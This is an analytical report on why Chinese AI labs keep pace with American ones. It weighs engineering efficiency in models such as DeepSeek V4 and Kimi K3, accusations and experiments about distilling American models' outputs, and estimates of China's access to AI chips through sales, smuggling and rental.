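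Amodei thought R1 less impressive than V3 because labs in early 2025 had spent so little on RL for reasoning that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies with a good pre-trained model could therefore match OpenAI's o1. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for R1 fits this account. Amodei's prediction that this period would soon end has held up less well, since 18 months later Chinese labs were still releasing reasoning models within months of the frontier.

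Epoch AI's figures for the reasoning models are consistent with Amodei's. It estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and offers a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, ten times as much. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. A tenfold difference is only slightly more than the eightfold one that Amodei considered normal, and both numbers are too rough for the gap between eight and ten to mean much.

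### What DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 added

In 2026 the two labs used their savings differently. DeepSeek worked on reducing the computation and memory that long texts require. V4 extends sparse attention by merging the stored entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, then selecting the most relevant merged entries. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and use all the entries. The most recent tokens stay uncompressed, since they usually matter most. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 needed and 10% of the KV cache, even though it uses more parameters on each token. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of the computation and 7% of the cache.

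DeepSeek also reorganised how chips work together. The experts of a large model sit on many chips, and tokens have to travel between them. V4's software splits the experts into small waves, so that one wave calculates while the tokens for the next are still in transit. DeepSeek reports that this makes the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. It also reduces the harm from slower connections between chips. Scarcity plausibly shaped this design. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections to comply with the first export controls.

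Moonshot used its efficiency gains to build a larger model. According to the blog genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues that open models had become much better at using compute after pre-training but had mostly stayed near a trillion parameters, and that the gap to the best closed models would widen unless open models grew larger. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report itself, states that the model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters on each token, more than twice as many as V4-Pro and over three times as many as K2.

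Three changes made this practical. Moonshot replaced ordinary attention in most layers with Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with every token, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. A fixed-size summary loses detail, so some layers still use a form of MLA, which gives them access to the whole text. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 24 MLA layers in the released model, with MLA in every fourth layer and the last.

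The second change, which Moonshot calls Attention Residuals, lets K3's layers directly retrieve the outputs of earlier groups of layers. In most models, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the contributions of early layers fade as the total grows. DeepSeek changed the same part of V4 differently, by carrying several totals in parallel and mixing them under a mathematical constraint that stops the signal from growing out of control.

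Finally, K3 is a very sparse mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses 16 of 896 experts. The usual ways of balancing load become hard to tune with so many experts, so K3 calculates the adjustment for each one directly from the distribution of the router's scores. Moonshot also changed the Muon optimiser so that it treats each attention head separately.

In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI says these changes, together with better data and training recipes, improved scaling efficiency about 2.5-fold. This means K2's recipe would have needed about 2.5 times the compute to get the same result.

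For post-training, Moonshot trained nine specialist models, one for each combination of three fields (general tasks, agent work and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, then distilled them into one. DeepSeek did much the same for V4, with separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding. Both labs distilled from their own models. Moonshot had K3 practise agent work in small virtual computers, and created 51.2 million of them during training and testing. An early version of K3 also did most of the team's optimisation of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on the chips. Faster kernels reduce the computing time that later experiments need.

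### How people received Kimi K3

About a week before Kimi K3 launched, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs had too little compute to truly reach the frontier. After the launch, its founder, Dylan Patel, said that a small, extremely talented team with strong research on RL, model design and data had made up for much of the deficit. He added that the deficit was smaller than it appeared because Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. The Nasdaq fell 1.4% the day after the launch as investors took in a strong model from a company with much less compute, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Tech stocks had already been falling, so K3 was only part of the cause.

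*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected that the White House had shown no evidence for its charge that Moonshot distilled K3 from Claude Fable 5. Michiel Bakker, who works at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results seemed "impossible to explain through distillation alone". Google DeepMind competes with Moonshot, so he had no obvious reason to flatter it. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, judged that distillation had contributed to a relatively small degree at most. Lambert has built open models and favours them, but he had also met part of the Kimi team in China. The researchers' strongest argument is that K3 did well on many different kinds of task and that Moonshot had published the designs it relied on. scaling01 counted only 37 days between Fable 5's public release and K3's, but still thinks that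 distillation accounts for some of the progress of Chinese models.

Bakker and Lambert ruled out distillation as a full explanation for the pace, which makes efficient engineering more plausible. But rented or smuggled chips could still have contributed a lot.

### Whether the savings favour Chinese labs

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods and often their code, so an American lab can adopt any method it lacks and run it on ten times the compute. Amodei expected this in January 2025. American companies publish much less, so outsiders can't easily tell which of the savings they already had. Some of the ideas were public before Chinese labs used them. Lambert traces Kimi Delta Attention to academic work published in late 2024, and Nvidia's recent Nemotron models also combine different kinds of attention.

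Finding new methods also takes compute. A lab has to test whether an idea that works in a small model still works in a large one, and most ideas fail. Epoch AI finds that AI labs use most of their compute for experiments, including MiniMax and Zhipu, which spent much more on experiments than on their final training runs. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as those two companies combined. When Lambert joked to Kimi researchers that an average researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand top-end chips to use, they were shocked.

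Scarcity may still help labs take risks. Epoch notes that a lab with small training runs wastes less compute when an experiment fails, so it can try riskier designs, while a lab with an enormous run has good reason to stay with what it knows. But some inventions save more compute on larger models, which benefits the labs with the most chips, and the Transformer (the design underlying nearly all language models), scaling laws and reasoning models all came from labs with plenty of compute. Epoch doubts that efficiency can close a tenfold gap in compute. Amodei rejected scarcity as the explanation. He argued that DeepSeek had not been much shorter of compute than American companies and owed its results to very talented engineers.

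K3 does not fit the efficiency view well, because Moonshot achieved its performance partly by building a bigger model. scaling01 cites the head of the coding company Cursor as saying that Claude Opus and GPT models are about the size of Cursor's own model, which has 1.5 trillion parameters. If that includes Claude Opus 4.8, K3 beat it on most of Moonshot's chosen tests with nearly twice as many parameters. The reported 2.5-fold gain from K2 to K3 also took a year, which is slower than the fourfold annual gain Amodei had guessed for the industry. The two figures are not fully comparable, since Amodei's allows for better hardware, but they are not evidence that Moonshot was improving its methods faster than everyone else.

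A large model is also expensive to run. Even at four bits per parameter, K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, too much for a single Nvidia DGX B200 server to run the model, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips. According to The Decoder, K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, only about 10% less than OpenAI's higher-ranked GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.04) and about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 ($1.80). Earlier open-weight Chinese models had been much cheaper. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, found K3 very good but "very token hungry", and using more tokens per answer offsets some of the advantage of a low price per token.

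K3 looks better on Moonshot's internal coding test, where it scored four points below Fable 5 at 38% of the cost, genaiassembling reports. All of these comparisons use the prices customers pay, which include each company's profit margin, so they are weak evidence of how much compute an answer takes.

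## The case that training on American models' outputs explains the pace

American labs and security agencies argue that Chinese labs get much of their good training material through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks distillation speeds up some steps of training and is becoming less important. Both sides agree that Chinese labs do it but disagree about how much of a model's ability comes from it, which depends partly on how distillation works.

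### How one model teaches another

At each step a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has 100,000 entries or more. In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers published in 2015, the weaker model (the student) sees all the probabilities of the stronger one (the teacher). Training minimises

Σ *p*ₜ(*x*) · log( *p*ₜ(*x*) / *p*ₛ(*x*) )

where *p*ₜ(*x*) is the teacher's probability for token *x*, *p*ₛ(*x*) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero only when the two agree. If the teacher gives "so" 70%, "but" 20% and "because" 10%, the student learns from one position that "so" is the likeliest word and "but" a reasonable alternative.

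Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written for Interconnects in response to Anthropic's first accusations, points out that nobody can do this with Claude or GPT, because companies that sell access to a model don't send customers those probabilities. The student gets only the token the teacher sampled and trains on it as in ordinary SFT, minimising −log *p*ₛ(*x*). Averaged over many samples, this pushes the student towards the same probabilities, but each token carries much less information, so the lab needs more text.

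The most direct way to use a teacher model is to have it write worked answers for SFT. Answers that include the reasoning are especially valuable because the student can imitate each step. A stronger model can also clean a lab's existing data by finding duplicates and faulty reasoning. For RL, it can write tasks and the tests that check the results, or grade the student's attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants tougher action against the practice, explains why a strong grader matters. Checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes little ability, but judging whether a large program still works after a model has rewritten it in another language takes a lot.

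In a newer form, on-policy distillation, the student attempts the task itself and the teacher scores every token. This helps the student learn to recover from its own mistakes, which it never learns by practising only on the teacher's text. It also gives the student more feedback than RL, where an attempt of 10,000 tokens may get a single score. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Alibaba reported for Qwen3 that the method took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of RL and gave better results.

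On-policy distillation needs the teacher model's probabilities, so labs use models they can run themselves, which don't have to come from an American company. DeepSeek used it to merge V4's specialists, and Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers. Zhipu used an earlier version of GLM-5 as the teacher, which restored skills that had faded during later training.

### Ordinary distillation and the disputed kind

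Nearly every developer distils. Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). OpenAI sells tools that let business customers train smaller models on its outputs, according to CNAS, and academics distil commercial models for research.

American labs also learn from other companies' models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights, which gave Thinking Machines a legal way to do this. In a more contentious case, Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reported OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

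The method is the same in all these cases, so the dispute is about permission. American companies forbid customers to use a model's outputs to build a competing model, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Lambert recalls that academics and small model builders in the US once worried about such terms, but that no company took action against them.

### The accusations

OpenAI first raised the matter in early 2025, soon after R1 came out, saying that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect outputs for distillation, Reuters reported in The News. Google has described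 a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, without naming who was behind it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its reply. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, issued a memo on "industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported much larger counts and named more companies.

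The table combines Anthropic's two reports. The token estimates use Lambert's assumption, made for the February figures, of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Main targets or uses, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading for RL, replies on politically sensitive topics |
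| Moonshot | Reported in February | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Agent work, coding, use of computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding agents, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 230–575 billion | Reasoning, replies to Kimi users |
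| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 120–300 billion | Reasoning, replies to DeepSeek users |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Reasoning, data cleaning, grading |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 4–10 billion | Data for SFT and RL, grading |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, and Anthropic reports that Alibaba used it to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The traffic would come to roughly 1.4 to 3.6 trillion tokens, or 4% to 10% of the 36 trillion tokens used to pre-train Qwen3-Max. For comparison, Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning dataset had 20 billion tokens.

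The counts probably overstate the training data. An agent can make dozens of exchanges on a single task, usually resending much of the same text each time. Some of the traffic also served other purposes. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training software, and Anthropic accuses both DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing customers' requests to Claude and showing them the replies. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already collected. But Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects, and only on its own models. Its figures come from its own records, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these labs and campaigns for export controls.

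On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of data from distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also said Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

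Parts of the advisory are inconsistent, so it is better evidence that the companies collected outputs than of which outputs trained which model. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it could only have helped with later versions of those models. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI itself releases for free.

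Beijing rejected the agencies' charge. DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers had already told the referees of their *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained text written by such models.

One popular piece of evidence for distillation is that Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as American ones. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes tests by a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. When probed, Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. A model could learn either answer from deliberate distillation or from chatbot transcripts on the web, which weakens the evidence.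 Lambert thinks that in many Chinese models the misidentification does come from fine-tuning on Claude's outputs.

### What experiments have found

In the best-known public experiment, DeepSeek fine-tuned much smaller Qwen models on solutions written by its own R1. The smallest trained on 800,000 examples, according to *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2026). *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares these models with Qwen models of the same sizes trained on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The scores are percentages of problems solved on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the harder AIME contest.

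| Student's parameters | MATH, 1,000 examples | MATH, DeepSeek's version | AIME, 1,000 examples | AIME, DeepSeek's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 87 | 91 | 37 | 83 |
| 14 billion | 79 | 90 | 23 | 59 |
| 7 billion | 74 | 88 | 10 | 37 |
| 1.5 billion | 43 | 82 | 7 | 40 |

Smaller student models keep most of the ability on MATH but lose more than half of it on AIME. More examples help most when the student is small or the problems are hard. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth more than three percentage points and the order of the two smallest models is not meaningful. The 83% score is also probably a little high by chance. *Beyond Scaling Law* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 66% for the same 32-billion-parameter model over 16 runs on the 2024 contest.

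Returns diminish as the dataset grows. *Harnessing Negative Signals* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that matched DeepSeek's with 131,000 training examples instead of 800,000, by also learning from the teacher model's failed attempts.

Fine-tuning on fewer than a thousand examples can change a model a great deal. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on R1's answers to all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, one answer per problem, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. Its score on the 2024 contest rose from 16.8% to 61.2%. Versions of the same base model that other teams trained with RL alone, on between 8,000 and 57,000 problems, scored between 27% and 51%.

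The student learned, in part, to check its work and try other approaches. Its answers contained many more words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which mark these steps in R1's output. When the researchers blocked these words, the score fell to 50.3%, and the model sometimes switched to Chinese to express the same doubts. The team later published the study at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, as *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The paper again links the gains to trying several approaches and noticing mistakes.

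Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model could already solve 46.9% of the problems at least once in eight tries. Afterward it could solve 82.7%, so distillation extended what the model could solve as well as making it more reliable. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found that on-policy distillation did less to extend what small models could solve. On two easier tests, the models solved nearly the same problems before and after distillation when given enough tries. The only clear gain was on the 2026 AIME, for a model with four billion parameters.

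Wu and colleagues at the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and China Mobile took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained to follow instructions and trained it further on 1,000 examples. Its AIME score rose from 17.5% to 57.1% with R1 as the teacher, and to 67.5% with QwQ-32B, a much smaller Alibaba model that scored slightly lower than R1 on the same contest. A training run took about nine hours on one server with eight H800 chips. That would cost about $144 at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, not counting the cost of training the teacher.

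Few published experiments use American commercial models as teachers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training a Llama model with three billion parameters on outputs from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from about 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3%. On MATH, a harder set, the model reached 12% to 16%, compared with 11% from final answers alone, so the teachers' reasoning added little there.

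Training on another model's outputs may not improve a model that is already capable. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 68.4% of a MATH test before such training and 67.8% after learning from a Qwen model twice its size. Training it on answers without any reasoning lowered its score to 31.4%.

The student models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than a flagship such as Kimi K3. The experiments suggest that distillation helps most with skills the teacher has and the student lacks, which may be why the harvesting described in Anthropic's reports concentrates on coding and agent work, where Claude is strong. The experiments don't show how much Kimi or Qwen gained. According to CNAS, measuring that would require training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars,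 and outsiders have neither the base models nor the data.

### Whether the harvests explain the pace

Lambert calls training data from other models arguably the most useful everyday tool an AI researcher has. He thought the February harvests by MiniMax and Moonshot could meaningfully improve their post-training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. Still, he doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese labs' post-training, mainly because RL now accounts for so much of a model's ability.

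In RL, a model learns from its own attempts. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute because the algorithm changes how likely the model is to repeat its own steps. Generating the model's own attempts takes most of the compute in RL, and the lab has to do it on chips it controls. Distilled examples are used earlier in training. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert describes them as a way to start a model off in a new field, before a long process of filtering, further fine-tuning and RL. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead.

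A good start can still save a lot of compute. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 tries, and a lab gives it 16 attempts at each problem. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

DeepSeek's GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, so the lab would waste about 98% of its problems. If distilled examples raise the model's success rate to 5%, the chance of at least one success becomes

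1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

Without the examples, the lab would need about 820 attempts per problem for the same chance, 51 times as many. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why distillation helps most when a lab is short of chips and entering a field where its model almost always fails. Once the model succeeds fairly often, most of the advantage disappears.

A lab can also get RL started without a stronger teacher, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. One way is to have the model try each problem many times, fine-tune it on the successful attempts and repeat, which uses more compute than learning from a stronger model. Another is to pay experts for worked solutions. American labs do this, so they also start from someone else's reasoning. CNAS takes China's lack of a comparable industry supplying expert solutions as a sign that its labs depend on distillation.

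Anthropic made a different argument in its September report, writing that distillation in its own research gave significant gains in agent work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these labs had harvested. It published no scores or sample sizes, so readers can't tell how large the gains were or how capable the student model was beforehand. The experiments with 920 and 1,000 examples make the claim plausible. They don't contradict Lambert, because a small set of examples can start a skill that RL then has to build up.

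Anthropic also argues that the gains spread to tasks the distiller didn't target, because reasoning is a general skill. Hu and colleagues trained only on mathematics problems, yet their model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, rose from 34.9% to 60%. Wu and colleagues saw a rise on the same test from 48.5% to 62.6% with R1 as the teacher, but they warn that larger sets of distilled examples often make a model worse outside the field it trained on.

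If a model needs only a small number of another model's outputs to start learning a skill, the amount of output that labs collected is weak evidence of how much it contributed. The agencies nevertheless inferred from the scale that distillation was "the critical core" of Chinese development. CNAS similarly argued that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for such competitive firms to spend so much on distillation if it weren't worthwhile. The spending is good evidence that distillation is worthwhile, but a lab would also do it if it only saved money on data.

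CNAS also wrote that the February harvest, even split among the three labs, exceeded R1's entire SFT dataset "by orders of magnitude", citing Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for that dataset. If Lambert's figure of 150 to 400 billion tokens were split equally, each lab would have 8 to 21 times as much as the R1 dataset, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The actual split was far from equal, and DeepSeek's share was smaller than the R1 dataset.

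Kimi K3 is the hardest case to settle. The agencies backed the White House's accusation that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have any effect as a teacher. Labs can start collecting data from a new model quickly. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But turning new outputs into a better model takes experiments. Lambert reports that open projects have had trouble using the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better, as QwQ did for Wu and colleagues.

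Anthropic's account of Moonshot in September names Opus as the main model involved and doesn't mention Fable. The same report says Zhipu tried to distill Fable but gave up because of the model's safeguards against hacking. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic left out, but the public evidence makes it more plausible that K3 was trained on the outputs of older Claude models.

According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu built hacking exercises, collected solutions from another American lab's best model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. GLM-5.3 improved at hacking, but its measured lag in that skill was not clearly shorter than GLM-5.2's. The tests differed, so the comparison can't show that the data had no effect, but it suggests that deliberately distilling a skill was not enough to close the gap in it.

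The White House memo claimed that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. A student can overtake its teacher if it also learns from other sources. Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and Lambert credits much of that to good distillation from Opus. Wu and colleagues' best model, which began as a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, scored 81.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.2% for R1.

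Even analysts who want Washington to act against unauthorised distillation make a weaker claim than the agencies do. Cheung, whose study for the Jamestown Foundation documents Chinese military interest in the technique, calls its role important but "not decisive". Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told the Senate that the evidence of distillation was strong. But she thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese labs keep up. She rated several other factors at least as important.

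Chinese labs would also have other models to learn from if they lost access to American ones. CNAS warns that once one Chinese company has distilled an American model's skills into its own model, its rivals can freely distil from that model. Lambert adds that open-weight models may be easier to learn from, because a lab can run and modify them itself.

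## The case that access to American chips explains the pace

A lab needs chips whether it trains on its own data or on another model's outputs, and some analysts argue that Chinese labs have far more American chips than one would expect given the export controls. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and is concerned about risks from AI, argued this in a 2026 podcast episode. It acknowledges that Chinese labs are talented and inventive, but expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. The charity wants to show that the US government could slow AI development without handing China the lead, which is easier to believe if China depends on American hardware. Anthropic, which campaigns for stricter controls, makes a similar case in *2028* (2026), but puts as much weight on distillation as on chips.

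### Compute gaps between countries, labs and training runs

80,000 Hours puts American compute at about 16 times China's, without explaining how it got the figure. Other estimates are lower. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of AI compute and China 12%, a ratio of about 6 to 1. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a ratio of 5 to 1.

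The ratio depends heavily on which chips an analyst counts as China's. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that manages about 2 × 10¹⁵. The unit ignores memory and software, so it flatters some chips and undersells others. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up the chips from each source:

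| Source of the chips | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from American companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Without smuggled and rented chips, China's total would fall by half and the ratio between the two countries would double. If all the rented chips are American, American chips already make up 68% of the total, about the share 80,000 Hours expects for 2027. ChinaTalk is confident of the total only to within a factor of ten. A second ChinaTalk writer also got 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's AI companies need for their workloads, though ChinaTalk concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

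These figures roughly show how much American chips add to China's computing power. The world's leading chip designers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in all. If China has 2.8 million, everyone else has about six times as many. If China had only the 904,000 that Chinese companies made, and everyone else had the rest, they would have about 21 times as many.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of compute, 60% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese labs, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, Epoch AI estimates. OpenAI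 has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

o1's training run used about 10 times as much compute as R1's, and Grok 4's used 33 times as much as Qwen3-Max's. The second ratio probably overstates the Chinese labs' disadvantage, because Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 used its compute inefficiently.

RAND compares a country's chips to production lines. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many different ones or sell them everywhere. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, less than 0.1% of the number ChinaTalk estimates China now has. A national shortage therefore does little to stop one lab from training one good model, but it limits how many labs can do so at once, how many ideas they can test first and how many users they can serve afterwards.

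### How two Chinese labs divide their compute

MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) had to publish their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which makes them the only Chinese labs whose compute spending outsiders can break down. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, worked out how much of it went on the final runs that produced released models. They started from estimates of each model's training compute and converted them to dollars:

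cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training. DeepSeek's published figures for V3 imply 23%, which is within that range, based on roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ pre-training operations over 2.664 million H800 chip-hours at 8-bit precision.

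The final runs took 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, compared with about 10% at OpenAI in 2024. MiniMax's share is high partly because of its video model, Hailuo, which accounted for about 40% of its training costs. Applying these shares to the research spending in Epoch AI's breakdown gives approximate figures in millions of dollars:

| Company and period | Final runs | Experiments and other research | Serving users |
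|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 32 | 110 | 38 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 23 | 160 | 9 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 (with experiments) | – | 2,700 |

At annual rates, MiniMax and Z.ai together spent about $620 million on compute, and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, 11 times as much. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its internal projections, so they are less reliable than the Chinese companies' audited ones. The Chinese companies also used a much smaller share of their compute spending to serve users, 21% at MiniMax and 5% at Z.ai, compared with 40% at Anthropic.

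Denain and Wu reasoned that a follower can see what succeeded at the frontier, so it should be able to skip some experiments and should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai doesn't.

### Licensed sales and chips just below the limits

About 86% of the compute that China bought legally came from chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to fit under the US limits. The first controls, in October 2022, covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made slightly weakened versions, the A800 and H800, and Chinese companies bought nearly 240,000 of them before Washington restricted those too a year later. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic power of its best chips but very fast memory, which suits inference. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US required licences for them in April 2025. Washington relented that July, but Beijing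 then restricted imports itself. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for the H200, a much stronger chip, case by case. Exports to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could let in up to a million chips, about four times as much compute as China could make that year. Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese production is much higher, at 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei alone in 2026. By that estimate, a million H200s, each counted as about one H100-equivalent, would roughly double China's new supply.

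Few of these chips reached the mainland. Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying them, to protect domestic chip makers. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that China had received only a "very small quantity", according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The same month, Beijing prepared to allow limited purchases. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as temporary relief for companies short of training capacity. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

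In November Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China without giving a reason. Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* repeats a Reuters report that several large Chinese companies had received about 10,000 H200s each and that another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. If that is right, the chips in Hong Kong have more computing power than all those China had legally bought before. But Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of these products to China for the quarter ending 25 October. That is $4,000 for each of the 600,000 chips, far less than an H200 costs, so probably either most of them were still unsold or the count is too high.

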